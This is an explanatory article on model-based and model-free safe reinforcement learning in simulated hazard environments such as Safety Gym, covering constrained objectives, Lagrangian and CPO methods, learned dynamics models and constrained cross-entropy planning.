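# Model-based safe reinforcement learning in environments with hazards: why agents collide or stop moving, and how they compare with model-free methods

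## What is the task, and what counts as acting safely?

Safe reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program that learns by trial and error, to do a task without causing damage along the way. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent only to do the task. After each action, the agent receives a number called the reward, and it learns to favour actions that bring more of it. A chess program can lose ten thousand games harmlessly while it learns this way, but a robot on a factory floor could hit people and machines long before it learned not to. Researchers therefore give the agent a second number, called the cost, which marks behaviour it should avoid. They do most of this work in simulation, where a crash breaks nothing.

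Some agents also learn a model of their surroundings, which predicts the results of their actions. Many of these agents still run into hazards, and some avoid them only by hardly moving, even though a model should help an agent foresee a collision and choose another action. Whether they do better than agents without models depends a good deal on the task and on how much unsafe behavior the designers tolerate.

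Much of the evidence comes from two collections of simulated environments. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt and extended it after maintainers stopped supporting software it depended on.

### One robot, one goal, eight hazards

In SafetyPointGoal1, one of the easier environments, a small robot called Point must reach a circular goal on a flat floor. Each time it does, the goal moves to a new place and everything else stays put. An episode, or one complete attempt, lasts 1,000 steps in Safety-Gymnasium. The code in Safety-Gymnasium's *Task Example* scatters eight hazards over an area of 3 by 3 metres. Each is a circle 0.2 metres in radius, and together they cover roughly a ninth of the area. The robot can drive through a hazard without slowing down,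 but it incurs a cost of 1 for every step it spends inside. The simulator shuffles the layout at the start of each episode, so an agent would gain nothing by memorising one good route.

The state is everything that determines what can happen next, including the robot's position, speed and heading, and the locations of the goal and hazards. The agent receives only some of this information directly, in the form of an observation. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) describes the observation as twelve readings from the robot's own motion sensors plus three rings of sixteen distance readings, one each for the goal, the hazards and the vases (fragile blocks). From these sixty numbers, the agent must produce an action, which is a pair of real numbers between -1 and 1. One number sets the force that drives the robot forward or backward,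 and the other makes it turn. The policy is the function that maps observations to actions, or to a probability distribution over actions, and learning means changing the policy.

Most of the reward comes from approaching the goal. As Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* defines it, the distance reward at step *t* is

$$r_t = (D_{\text{last}} - D_{\text{now}})\,\beta,$$

where *D* is the distance from robot to goal before and after the step and β is a scaling factor. The robot also gets a bonus of 1 each time it arrives. If one adds up the distance rewards between one goal and the next, all the intermediate distances cancel, and what remains is β times the starting distance minus the final one. The route makes no difference to this sum. A robot that goes round a hazard collects the same distance reward as one that drives through it. What it loses is time, and with only 1,000 steps available, lost time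 means fewer goals.

That is enough to make crossing hazards attractive. Ji and colleagues trained PPO, a widely used learning algorithm that ignores cost, on this task. After training, its average cost was about 48 per episode. Level 2 of the same task has ten hazards and ten vases in an area of 4 by 4 metres, and the robot also incurs a cost for touching or moving a vase. PPO's reward was almost the same on both levels (26.3 on level 1 and 26.4 on level 2), but its average cost rose to 159 on level 2.

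The other tasks keep the same structure. In Push, the robot must move a box to the goal, and at the higher level pillars as well as hazards are in the way. In Button, it must press whichever button is lit, without pressing a wrong one or touching the "gremlins", objects that move about on their own. The robot's body also varies. Car has two separately driven wheels, which it must coordinate both to go forward and to turn. Doggo has four legs with three controls in each. Ant, which Ji and colleagues added, has four legs and eight motors. Walking is a substantial problem for Doggo and Ant even without safety constraints, which matters when interpreting their scores.

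### Two meanings of "continuous"

It is common to describe the problem as one of continuous safe actions, and "continuous" can mean two things here.

Point's action values are continuous. Its controls accept any real number in their range, so the agent cannot try every option as a program can try every legal move in chess. It needs either a policy that outputs the numbers directly or a way to sample candidates and compare them. Small differences can matter, since a slightly sharper turn may take the robot past a hazard instead of over it. Because one of the two controls sets a force, the robot also carries speed from one step into the next. By the time it reaches the edge of a hazard, there may be no permitted action that stops it soon enough, so any mistake would have happened several steps earlier.

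"Continuous" can also mean without a break, as in an unbroken run of safe actions, and here the length of the episode does the damage. Suppose that the robot runs a 0.1% risk of a violation on every step, independently of all the other steps. The chance that it gets through a whole episode without one is

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37.$$

An agent that is safe on 99.9% of its steps still has a violation in nearly two out of three 1,000-step episodes. To complete nine in ten episodes without a violation, it would have to cut the risk to about 0.01% per step. At a risk of 1% per step, only about four in every 100,000 episodes would be free of violations.

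For a given average cost, assuming that violations are independent usually underestimates the share of episodes without one, because violations cluster. A robot that has entered a hazard typically needs several steps to leave it, and some random layouts are much harder than others, so the same number of unsafe steps tends to fall into fewer episodes than independence would predict. Clean runs can still be rare. Of the 3,442 recorded runs of the level 2 task that Younger used, only 329 lasted the full 1,000 steps without a violation. He treats the policy behind these recordings as unknown, so the figure does not measure what a good agent can achieve.

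### Reward to maximise, cost to limit

Hazards are given a separate cost because subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward for each step inside a hazard would require the designer to choose the penalty before training, with no way to know the right value. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the pay is high enough relative to the fine, reckless driving is the better strategy. If the penalty is too severe, Ray and colleagues point out, the agent may fail to learn anything. They instead set the acceptable amount of cost and let the algorithm find the penalty that achieves it.

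The formal version of this is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the present state and action, and not on how the agent got there. In the form that Ray and colleagues use for their experiments, the agent looks for a policy π that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\right] \le d.$$

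Here $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and cost at step *t*, *T* is the end of the episode, and *d* is the cost limit. 𝔼 is the expected value, or the average over many episodes with different layouts and any randomness in the policy. The cost is 1 if the agent did anything unsafe on that step and 0 otherwise. A CMDP may have several costs, each with its own limit, but the benchmark combines them into one, usually with a limit of 25 per episode.

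Two of the three standard measurements come straight from the formula. The episode return is the total reward in an episode, and the episode cost is the total cost; researchers report both as averages. They describe how the agent behaves at the point when someone measures it, which is usually at the end of training. They do not reveal how many collisions the agent had on the way there. For that, Ray and colleagues propose the cost rate,

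$$\rho_c = \frac{\text{total cost during training}}{\text{total number of steps during training}}.$$

If episodes last 1,000 steps and the cost limit is 25 per episode, an agent with a cost rate of at most 0.025 has stayed within the limit on average over all of training. Ray and colleagues chose a rate over a total so that they could compare training runs of different lengths. They acknowledge that averaging over a very long run can obscure very high costs at the start, and that a run in which the cost swings wildly can have the same cost rate as a steady one.

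Many algorithms optimise a slightly different quantity from the one researchers report. Discounting, which often makes the mathematics more convenient, multiplies a reward or cost *k* steps in the future by $\gamma^k$ for some γ below 1. Ji and colleagues define their CMDP this way and train with γ = 0.99, so a collision 100 steps ahead has only about 37% of the weight of an immediate one. However, they compare the episode's total undiscounted cost with the limit of 25.

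A more basic problem is that the cost function covers only what its designers thought to include. In SafetyPointGoal1, for example, there is one vase on the floor, and the designers attached no cost to hitting it. An agent that drives over the vase but avoids the hazards incurs no cost, so it counts as safe in the formal sense. Ray and colleagues acknowledge this kind of objection and reply that people could teach an agent its cost function through examples or preferences, as they already do with reward functions.

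### An average limit allows collisions

Under a limit of 25, the robot may spend 25 steps inside hazards in every episode. It may also complete 39 episodes without entering a hazard and then spend all 1,000 steps of the fortieth inside one, since that also averages 25. Both policies satisfy the constraint, and the formula ranks policies that satisfy it by return alone. A policy with an average cost of 2 therefore ranks no higher than one with an average cost of 24 and the same return.

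Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object that total cost does not show how long an agent stays unsafe without a break. They compare two paths with similar total cost through a simple two-dimensional world. On one path the agent spends eight steps in a row inside the forbidden zone, and on the other it never spends more than three. They consider the longer stay more harmful and propose measuring the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps as a fraction of the episode. This seems reasonable for a hazard such as a region of high temperature, but less obviously right for a fragile object, where the first touch may do all the damage. The 0/1 cost also does not measure force, so a gentle brush against a vase and a crash at full speed count the same for that step.

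The stricter alternative allows no violations, so $c_t = 0$ on every step of every episode. Younger adopts this rule and ends the episode at the first violation, arguing that in many real settings an agent cannot recover from one. He therefore reports the share of episodes that end in a violation and the reward the agent collected up to that point. His returns are not comparable with those from the ordinary benchmark, where a robot keeps collecting reward after crossing a hazard.

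The two standards are equivalent when the limit is zero, because costs are never negative and can average zero only if violations have probability zero. A limit slightly above zero still restricts how many episodes can contain a violation. Each such episode costs at least 1, so their share cannot exceed the average cost, and a limit of 0.1 guarantees that at least nine in ten episodes have no violations. The same reasoning gives no guarantee at a limit of 25. The CMDP framework also allows intermediate standards, such as a limit on the probability that an episode's cost exceeds some amount, but most benchmark results use the average.

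So readers may learn little about collisions from the word "safe" in a paper's results table, because satisfying a limit of 25 is a very different test from satisfying a limit near zero.

### Collision and idling

An agent can fail at this task by colliding or by idling. A collision here is any step on which the agent incurs a cost, whether it hits a solid object or drives onto a marked patch of floor. An idling agent avoids cost by making little or no progress on the task. It may stand still or move around in a safe corner.

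Idling is always available in the Goal task. The simulator puts the robot down in a safe place, and hazards do not move. If the robot never moves either, its distance to the goal stays the same, so the reward formula gives zero on every step, and so does the cost. The policy "do nothing" thus satisfies every possible cost limit, including zero, and achieves nothing whatever. (Button is different, because a gremlin can run into a parked robot.)

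This is why episode cost on its own is a poor guide. Ji and colleagues tested eight constrained algorithms with the Doggo robot on the level 2 Goal task, and seven of them had zero cost but returns below 0.1. PPO, which has no constraint, had a return of 42. Return on its own is no better a guide, since PPO also had a cost of 123. An agent can also have a high cost and a low return together. On the level 2 Button task with the Car robot, PPO-Lagrangian, a version of PPO with an adjustable penalty on cost, had a cost of 46, well over the limit, and a return of 1.2, compared with 19.3 for PPO.

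There is no agreed return below which an agent counts as idling. Comparison with an unconstrained agent on the same task is an imperfect guide, because the unconstrained agent earns part of its return by driving through hazards, so no safe agent could match it. Some loss of return is justified for the sake of safety. In one of Younger's experiments on the level 1 task, 57% of episodes ended in a violation when the planner kept no buffer around the hazards, compared with 7% when it kept a buffer of half a metre. The return peaked at 1.9 with a buffer of 0.1 metres and fell to 0.6 at half a metre. Whether the widest buffer is sensible caution or the beginning of idling depends partly on how much harm a collision would do in reality.

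The usual rule for ranking agents, from Ray and colleagues, puts every agent that breaks the cost limit below every agent that respects it, whatever their returns. Taken literally, this places a robot that never leaves its starting point above one that reaches many goals but breaks the limit with an average cost of 26. The rule makes sense if the limit is a real requirement, but one still has to check the return to tell whether a safe agent is useful. According to *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023), when the cost limit approaches zero, existing methods typically either exceed it or meet it without being able to complete the task.

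### Learning with and without a model

Agents can learn to handle this problem with or without predicting what their actions will do. A model-free method improves the policy directly from experience. After enough episodes in which driving forward with a hazard close ahead led to cost, the policy comes to turn away, although the agent has never learned to predict where the robot will be on the next step. A model-based method uses the recorded steps to fit a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, and usually learns to predict reward and cost as well. The agent can then try out actions in the model, either to choose its next move or to train a policy on imagined episodes. Imagined collisions cause no damage, and the agent may learn more from each real step. But the agent now works with predicted cost in place of real cost. Huang and colleagues write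 the constrained problem with the learned model in place of the real environment. If the model is wrong about where the robot will end up, the real cost can exceed the limit while the predicted cost stays below it.

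## How do model-free methods learn to avoid hazards?

Most model-free methods add a penalty for cost, like the collision fine in OpenAI's self-driving example, and adjust the penalty until the agent meets the cost limit.

The price is the Lagrange multiplier, λ. If $J_R$ is a policy's expected total reward, $J_C$ its expected total cost and *d* the cost limit, the agent looks for

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big).$$

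If a policy exceeds the limit, the minimisation can increase λ without bound, which drives the policy's objective value towards minus infinity. If a policy is below the limit, the best λ is zero and only reward counts. No algorithm solves this problem exactly for a neural network, so in practice training alternates small updates to the policy and the multiplier.

### PPO-Lagrangian, step by step

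PPO-Lagrangian trains in rounds of four stages. In the first stage, the agent runs its current policy for a batch of episodes. For the Point and Car robots, Ray and colleagues used batches of 30,000 environment steps (30 episodes) and trained for 10 million steps, or about 333 rounds.

The agent then estimates how much each action helped or hurt. It trains two networks, called critics, to estimate the future reward and the future cost from a given state. An action's advantage is the total reward or cost that follows it minus the policy's average total from the same state. For example, if the robot usually incurs a further cost of 6 from some position, but 10 after turning left, turning left has a cost advantage $A_C$ of 4. A high cost advantage is bad. The reward advantage $A_R$ is calculated the same way.

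Next, the agent changes the policy so that actions with a high value of $A_R - \lambda A_C$ become more likely. Suppose turning left also has a reward advantage of 3. Its combined value is 1 when λ = 0.5, so the robot will turn left more often, but -1 when λ = 1, so it will turn left less often. PPO limits how far one update can move the policy, because the advantages were estimated for the old policy and become less reliable as the new one moves away from it. After the update, the agent discards the batch.

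Finally, the multiplier changes according to the average cost of the batch:

$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_{\text{old}} + \eta\,(J_C - d)\big),$$

where η is a step size. TRPO-Lagrangian follows the same steps but uses TRPO, an older algorithm with a different restriction on the size of each policy update.

### Why the cost overshoots

The multiplier responds to cost only gradually. Suppose that the limit is 25, η is 0.025 and the multiplier starts at 1. For simplicity, suppose also that the average cost changes by 20 × (1 − λ) from one round to the next, where λ is the latest multiplier, so a multiplier of 1 holds the cost steady.

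| Round | Average cost | Excess over limit | New multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 20 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 35 | 10 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 20 | -5 | 1.625 |

By round 3 the cost is below the limit, yet the multiplier is higher than it was after round 1, when the cost was nearly twice the limit. The cost therefore keeps falling, to 7.5 in round 4 and 3.75 in round 5. The multiplier goes on shrinking for as long as the cost stays below 25. By round 7 it is down to about 0.29, and in round 8 the cost jumps to 39. (The example updates the multiplier before the policy in each round, as some implementations do. The opposite order adds another round of delay.)

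Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that engineers call this rule integral control, since the multiplier is a running sum of past excesses. The multiplier keeps growing until the cost falls back to the limit, so it peaks a quarter of a cycle after the cost does. They saw this pattern when they trained the Doggo robot on the level 1 Button task. A smaller step size makes the swings slower, but it also leaves the agent above the limit for longer. Existing proofs that Lagrangian methods converge assume that the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy, and Stooke and colleagues note that this implies the agent may go through many unsafe policies before it converges.

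Their remedy is PID control, which adds two terms to the sum. With $e_k$ for the excess cost in round *k*,

$$\lambda_k = \max\Big(0,\; K_I \sum_{j \le k} e_j + K_P\, e_k + K_D\,(e_k - e_{k-1})\Big).$$

The proportional term, with weight $K_P$, responds to the current excess and vanishes as soon as the excess does. The derivative term, with weight $K_D$, responds to the trend, so it can raise the penalty while the cost is still below the limit but climbing. In the example above, adding a proportional term with a weight of 0.025 changes the costs to 45, 25, 15, 15, 20 and 25, after which they peak at 27.5 and settle. Stooke and colleagues warn that the derivative term may cause instability.

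It is less clear whether PID control helps much on real tasks. Ji and colleagues found that a PID version of PPO spent less of its training far above the cost limit than PPO-Lagrangian did. But on the level 1 Goal task with the Car robot, it finished with 3% of unconstrained PPO's return and a cost about two and a half times the limit. *Sauté RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID control and TRPO-Lagrangian, even after considerable tuning.

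The augmented Lagrangian deals with the delay by penalising the square of the excess as well. Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025), in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, use it to train the policy inside a model-based agent, though the technique itself needs no model. If Δ is the predicted cost minus the limit, the penalty is

$$\lambda\Delta + \tfrac{\mu}{2}\Delta^2,$$

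as long as λ + μΔ is not negative. The price of a little more cost is then λ + μΔ, which rises at once when the agent exceeds the limit, much as it does with a proportional term. After each step, λ takes the value λ + μΔ, or zero if that is negative. The coefficient μ never decreases, so the pressure on a persistent violation keeps growing. The drawback is that an error in the predicted cost also moves the price further as μ grows.

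### CPO: a fresh constraint at every update

Constrained policy optimization, or CPO, does not carry a multiplier over from one round to the next. Instead, as Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, set it up, each update from the current policy $\pi_k$ is a small constrained problem of its own:

$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{\pi}\;\; & \mathbb{E}\,[A_R(s,a)] \\
\text{subject to}\;\; & J_C(\pi_k) + \tfrac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\,[A_C(s,a)] \le d, \\
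& \bar{D}_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k) \le \delta.
\end{aligned}$$

The expectations are over states from the old policy's experience and actions from the new policy. The middle line starts from the old policy's cost and adds the change that the cost advantages predict. The last line defines the trust region. KL divergence measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ, and δ caps the average difference. TRPO uses the same trust region without the cost constraint.

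Even this problem is too hard to solve exactly for a network with thousands of parameters. CPO therefore uses approximations around the current policy, linear for the reward and cost and quadratic for the KL divergence (*CSPO*, 2026). With only two parameters, the trust region would be an ellipse centred on the current policy, and a straight line would cut off the part where the predicted cost is too high. CPO moves to the point with the highest predicted reward in the remaining region. If no region remains, it ignores reward and takes a step to reduce cost.

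Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on how badly an exact solution of the small problem can exceed the limit:

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where ε is the largest average cost advantage, in absolute size, that the new policy has in any state. The bound is loose at ordinary settings. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the second term is about 1,400 × ε. If ε is only 0.1, the bound permits an excess of 140, although the discounted cost can never be more than 100 when each step costs at most 1. Achiam and colleagues also describe a more cautious update that would guarantee the limit, but they expect its steps to be too small to be practical. For a robot near a hazard, the weak point is the use of old states. A new policy that cuts corners more tightly will reach positions that the old data barely cover. Researchers still build on the method all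 the same, a recent case being *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026).

### Reusing old data and tracking the budget

PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO are on-policy methods, which means that they learn only from the latest policy's experience. An off-policy method keeps past steps in a replay buffer and trains on them repeatedly, so one collision can inform thousands of updates. It learns a cost critic $Q_C(s,a)$, an estimate of total future cost after taking action *a* in state *s*, by moving the estimate towards

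$$c + \gamma\, Q_C(s', a'),$$

where *c* is the recorded cost, *s′* is the recorded next state and *a′* is the action that the present policy would take there. Because *a′* comes from the present policy, the agent can learn from steps that an older policy took.

SAC-Lagrangian combines the Lagrangian approach with Soft Actor-Critic, an off-policy algorithm that also rewards the agent for varying its actions. It trains the policy to maximise the reward critic's estimate minus λ times the cost critic's estimate. According to Latyshev and colleagues, the extra efficiency comes with bias in the critics' estimates. This bias is a particular problem for safety because a policy trained to choose actions with low predicted cost will tend to choose those whose cost the critic underestimates.

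Constrained variational policy optimization (CVPO) is another off-policy method. For states in the replay buffer, it computes action probabilities that increase reward while meeting the cost limit and staying close to the old policy. It then trains the policy network to match those probabilities by supervised learning. CVPO solves for the multiplier anew in each round, which avoids the delay of updating it as a running sum.

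None of these policies accounts for the cost the agent has already incurred in the episode. Sauté RL adds the remaining safety budget to the state. With a budget of 25, a robot that has spent 20 steps in hazards observes that it has 5 left, or 20% of the total. If the budget runs out, a large penalty replaces the ordinary reward. Since the budget applies to each episode, the agent cannot offset one high-cost episode with many low-cost ones, as it can under an average limit.

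*Sauté RL* compares the methods on a Goal task with the Car robot, using episodes from training. The average safety cost was 0.22 for Sauté RL, 13.7 for the PID method, 16.8 for CPO and 19.9 for an agent without constraints. Task scores were all between 2.7 and 3.0. At least 99% of Sauté RL's episodes had no safety cost, so the remaining 1% or less must have averaged at least 22. The worst 1% of episodes had safety costs of at least 83 with the PID method and at least 68 with the unconstrained agent. The comparison favours Sauté RL somewhat, since the PID method and CPO are designed to limit only the average cost, not the cost of the worst episodes.

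### CPO and the Lagrangian methods in 2019

When Ray and colleagues introduced Safety Gym, they tested PPO, TRPO, their Lagrangian versions and CPO on all 18 environments with hazards or other unsafe elements. They set the cost limit at 25 and trained each agent three times from different random starting points. The table shows each algorithm's average results as fractions of PPO's. An excess of 0.59 means the agent exceeded the cost limit by 59% as much as PPO did.

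| Algorithm | Return | Excess over limit | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

The Lagrangian methods came close to the limit but lost most of their return. CPO kept most of its return but broke the limit on nearly every task. With Doggo, CPO exceeded the limit by slightly more than PPO did, while PPO-Lagrangian respected it fairly well but earned almost no return. These results contradicted the 2017 paper, which Joshua Achiam also co-wrote and in which CPO had done better. Ray and colleagues blame errors in CPO's approximations and suspect that the new environments were harder. They also left out a learned failure predictor used in the 2017 experiments, and they caution that hand-tuning may not have achieved the best performance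 from any of the algorithms.

The ranking depended on the code. Ji and colleagues ran their own implementations and two older collections on the level 1 Goal task with Point. With OpenAI's code, CPO had a cost of about 50 and PPO-Lagrangian about 19. With Ji and colleagues' code, CPO had a cost of about 28 and PPO-Lagrangian about 38. TRPO-Lagrangian stayed below 25 in all three collections. The 2019 results are good evidence that CPO's theoretical guarantee does not hold in practice, but weaker evidence that Lagrangian methods are safer in general.

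### Learning from collisions, and running out of them

A model-free agent has to incur costs to learn what causes them. An agent that averaged a cost of exactly 25 per episode throughout one of Ray and colleagues' 10-million-step runs would spend 250,000 steps in violation, yet it would count as safe the whole time by the benchmark's standard. On-policy methods are worse because they discard their data, so, as Ray and colleagues write, such agents "must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them". An agent with a replay buffer can keep learning from old collisions, but it still has to collide to collect that data.

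A cost limit near zero creates the opposite problem, because the critic has fewer collisions to learn from as the agent becomes safer. A batch of 30 episodes contains about 750 unsafe steps at an average cost of 25 per episode, but only about three at an average of 0.1. If a typical violation lasts three steps, more than a third of batches will contain no violations, and the agent will learn nothing from those batches about which actions are dangerous.

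Under a low cost limit, the multiplier can also rise much faster than it falls. An agent with zero cost is 0.1 below a limit of 0.1, so with the step size of 0.025 used earlier, the plain rule would need 400 rounds to lower the multiplier by 1, more than the 333 rounds in a whole training run for Point. Under a limit of 25, the same fall would take two rounds. A few high-cost batches early in training can therefore leave the multiplier too high for the rest of the run, and the agent may stop moving. A larger step size would speed up the recovery, but each high-cost batch would also raise the multiplier further.

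Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) report, as Huang and colleagues do, that agents often fail in one way or the other when the limit is near zero. In *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, they tested four earlier off-policy methods on a Safety Gym Goal task, aiming for zero cost. After training, the agents still violated the constraint on 1.8% to 5.2% of steps, compared with 5.4% for an agent trained without constraints. The safest method, which uses a network to set a separate multiplier for each state, also had the lowest return.

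Despite these weaknesses, model-free agents have the advantage of choosing actions without chaining predictions together, so errors can't build up from one predicted position to the next. A model that misplaces the robot by one centimetre per simulated step, always in the same direction, is off by 15 centimetres after 15 steps, and a hazard's radius is only 20 centimetres. A model-free agent learns from records of where the robot actually went, though its critics can still be wrong, and their errors can spread from one estimate to another during training. It also chooses actions quickly. Zhang and colleagues measured about half a millisecond per decision for the off-policy Lagrangian method on an ordinary desktop computer.

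## How does an agent use a learned model to choose safe actions?

A model-based agent fits a model of the next state, reward and cost to recorded steps, uses the model to help choose actions, adds the new steps to its data and repeats. The kind of model depends mainly on what the agent observes. If it observes a few dozen sensor readings, an ordinary neural network can predict the next readings directly. A camera image contains thousands of numbers, most of them irrelevant to the task, so agents that work from images usually compress each image first and predict the next compressed form.

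### An ensemble for sensor readings

An ensemble is a group of networks that all learn to predict the same thing. *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) uses an ensemble of four networks for the Point robot and five for Car. Each network learns to predict the next state by reducing its average squared error on 80% of the data, so the networks' predictions tend to be similar in familiar situations and different in unfamiliar ones. The spread of these predictions serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

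This spread does not measure randomness in the environment itself, which no amount of data would remove. To cover both, *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2018) combined ensembles with networks that output a probability distribution in place of a single prediction. Jayant and Bhatnagar (2022), in *Model-based Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via a Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithm*, use the same combination in their method, MBPPO-Lag. For each coordinate *i* of the next state, a network outputs a mean $\mu_i$ and a variance $\sigma_i^2$. Its loss on one recorded step is

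$$\sum_i \left[\frac{(\mu_i - s'_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2} + \ln \sigma_i^2\right],$$

where $s'_i$ is the value that actually followed. The fraction penalises errors, but less severely if the network predicted a large variance. The logarithm stops the network from predicting a large variance everywhere. Suppose that a network misjudges the robot's position by 2 centimetres. If it gave a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, the loss is 4, and if it gave 4 centimetres, the loss is about 3.0. The lowest possible loss, about 2.4, comes from a standard deviation of exactly 2 centimetres, so the network learns to predict the size of its own errors. This loss, the negative log-likelihood, remains in use. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains its ensemble with it and then simulates only where the model is sufficiently certain.

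Cost needs separate treatment because unsafe steps are rare. If they make up 2% of the data, a classifier that labels every state safe is right 98% of the time but detects no unsafe states. Liu and colleagues use a classifier built from decision trees to label predicted states as safe or unsafe. They store safe and unsafe steps separately so that they can cap the ratio between them in training. MBPPO-Lag avoids the problem because its equations use a learned model only to predict the next state, and use the environment's own reward and cost functions. This removes one source of error, but it works only if the designer can calculate the cost from the predicted state.

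Liu and colleagues also replace the agent's rings of distance readings with the relative coordinates of the goal and hazards, which they found easier for a dynamics model to learn. Jayant and Bhatnagar make a similar change. These inputs make the agent's task somewhat easier than it is with the standard readings.

### A world model for images

An image of 64 by 64 pixels with three colour channels contains 12,288 numbers, and a single image does not show how fast the robot is moving. A world model therefore needs to compress each image and retain information from earlier ones. SafeDreamer, developed by Huang and colleagues, takes its world model from DreamerV3, a general-purpose agent without safety constraints.

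At each step *t*, an encoder compresses the image $o_t$ into a code $z_t$, which consists of 48 variables with 48 possible values each. A recurrent network, which carries information forward from one step to the next, maintains a memory $h_t$. It also predicts the code before the image arrives, and $\hat z_t$ denotes this prediction. The memory and the code together form the model's state $s_t$. Three decoders use this state to predict the image, the reward $r_t$ and the cost $c_t$. With Huang and colleagues' weights, the training loss is

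$$\begin{aligned}
\sum_t \Big[\, & 0.1\,\text{KL}\big(z_t \,\|\, \text{sg}(\hat z_t)\big) + 0.5\,\text{KL}\big(\text{sg}(z_t) \,\|\, \hat z_t\big) \\
& - \ln O(o_t \mid s_t) - \ln R(r_t \mid s_t) - \ln C(c_t \mid s_t)\Big].
\end{aligned}$$

KL measures the difference between two probability distributions, here the encoder's code and the prediction of that code. The symbol sg ("stop gradient") marks a quantity that training treats as fixed.

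Both KL terms have the same value before weighting, but they train different parts of the model. The term with weight 0.5 keeps the code fixed and moves the prediction towards it, so the model learns to predict what will happen next. The term with weight 0.1 keeps the prediction fixed and moves the code towards it, so the encoder learns to leave out unpredictable details. A large weight on the second term would be risky, because the encoder could make prediction easy by leaving out almost everything, including the hazards.

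The other three terms are the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the decoders assigned to the image, reward and cost that occurred. For example, if the robot incurs a cost, the cost decoder's loss is about 0.1 if it had given that cost a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if it had given it a probability of 0.01. The image term trains the encoder to retain information about everything in view, including hazards the robot has not touched. Huang and colleagues found that this term and the size of the code both strongly affected how far SafeDreamer could reduce its cost.

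To simulate, the agent feeds each predicted code back into the recurrent network in place of a real one. It can predict reward and cost directly from the state, so it doesn't need to generate images.

### Searching for a safe sequence of actions

With online planning, the agent searches at every step for a good sequence of actions over the planning horizon. It performs only the first action, observes the result and searches again. Control engineers call this model predictive control. Replanning limits the effect of model errors because each search starts from a new observation of the real environment.

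There are far too many possible sequences to try them all. Point has two controls, so a sequence of 15 actions consists of 30 real numbers. The constrained cross-entropy method deals with this by sampling. Wen and Topcu (2018), in *Constrained Cross-Entropy Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, designed it to search for policies without a learned model. They sampled many settings of a policy's parameters, tried each one out and concentrated later samples around the best. Liu and colleagues and Huang and colleagues apply the same idea to sequences of actions inside a learned model:

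1. The agent starts with a normal distribution for each control at each future step, for instance with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. It draws several hundred action sequences from these distributions.
3. It simulates each sequence in the model and adds up the predicted reward and cost.
4. It discards the sequences whose predicted cost is above a threshold.
5. It ranks the remaining sequences by reward and keeps the best few, called the elites.
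6. It replaces each distribution's mean and standard deviation with those of the elites, and goes back to stage 2.

After a set number of rounds, the agent performs the first action of the plan it has reached. Huang and colleagues draw 500 sequences of 15 steps in each of six rounds. Liu and colleagues also draw 500 sequences per round, each 8 steps long, and keep 12 elites. They stop after about eight rounds, or sooner if the elites become nearly identical.

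When too few sequences pass the cost filter, for example because the robot is already inside a hazard, the agent ignores reward and ranks all the sequences by predicted cost. It takes those with the lowest cost as elites, so the next round's samples should be safer. Wen and Topcu use this fallback when the share of acceptable samples is below a chosen fraction, Huang and colleagues when the number of safe sequences is below a chosen minimum, and Liu and colleagues only when no sequence is safe. Wen and Topcu explain that cost comes first because people can usually accept a solution with less than the best possible reward, whereas even a small violation may have serious consequences.

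Here is one round with five invented sequences. A hazard lies between the robot and its goal. The threshold allows no unsafe steps, the agent requires at least two safe sequences, and it keeps two elites. The table shows only each sequence's first steering value, where positive numbers mean left.

| Sequence | First steering value | Predicted reward | Predicted unsafe steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0 | 1.0 | 4 |
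| B | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 |
| D | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 |
| E | -0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |

A and B have the highest rewards, but both cross the hazard. C, D and E pass the filter, and C and D become the elites. The new mean for the first steering value is 0.6 and the new standard deviation is 0.1, so about two-thirds of the next round's samples will start by steering left with a value between 0.5 and 0.7. The agent does the same calculation for every control at every step. Without the filter, A and B would have been the elites, with a mean of 0.1, and the search would have converged on a route over the hazard.

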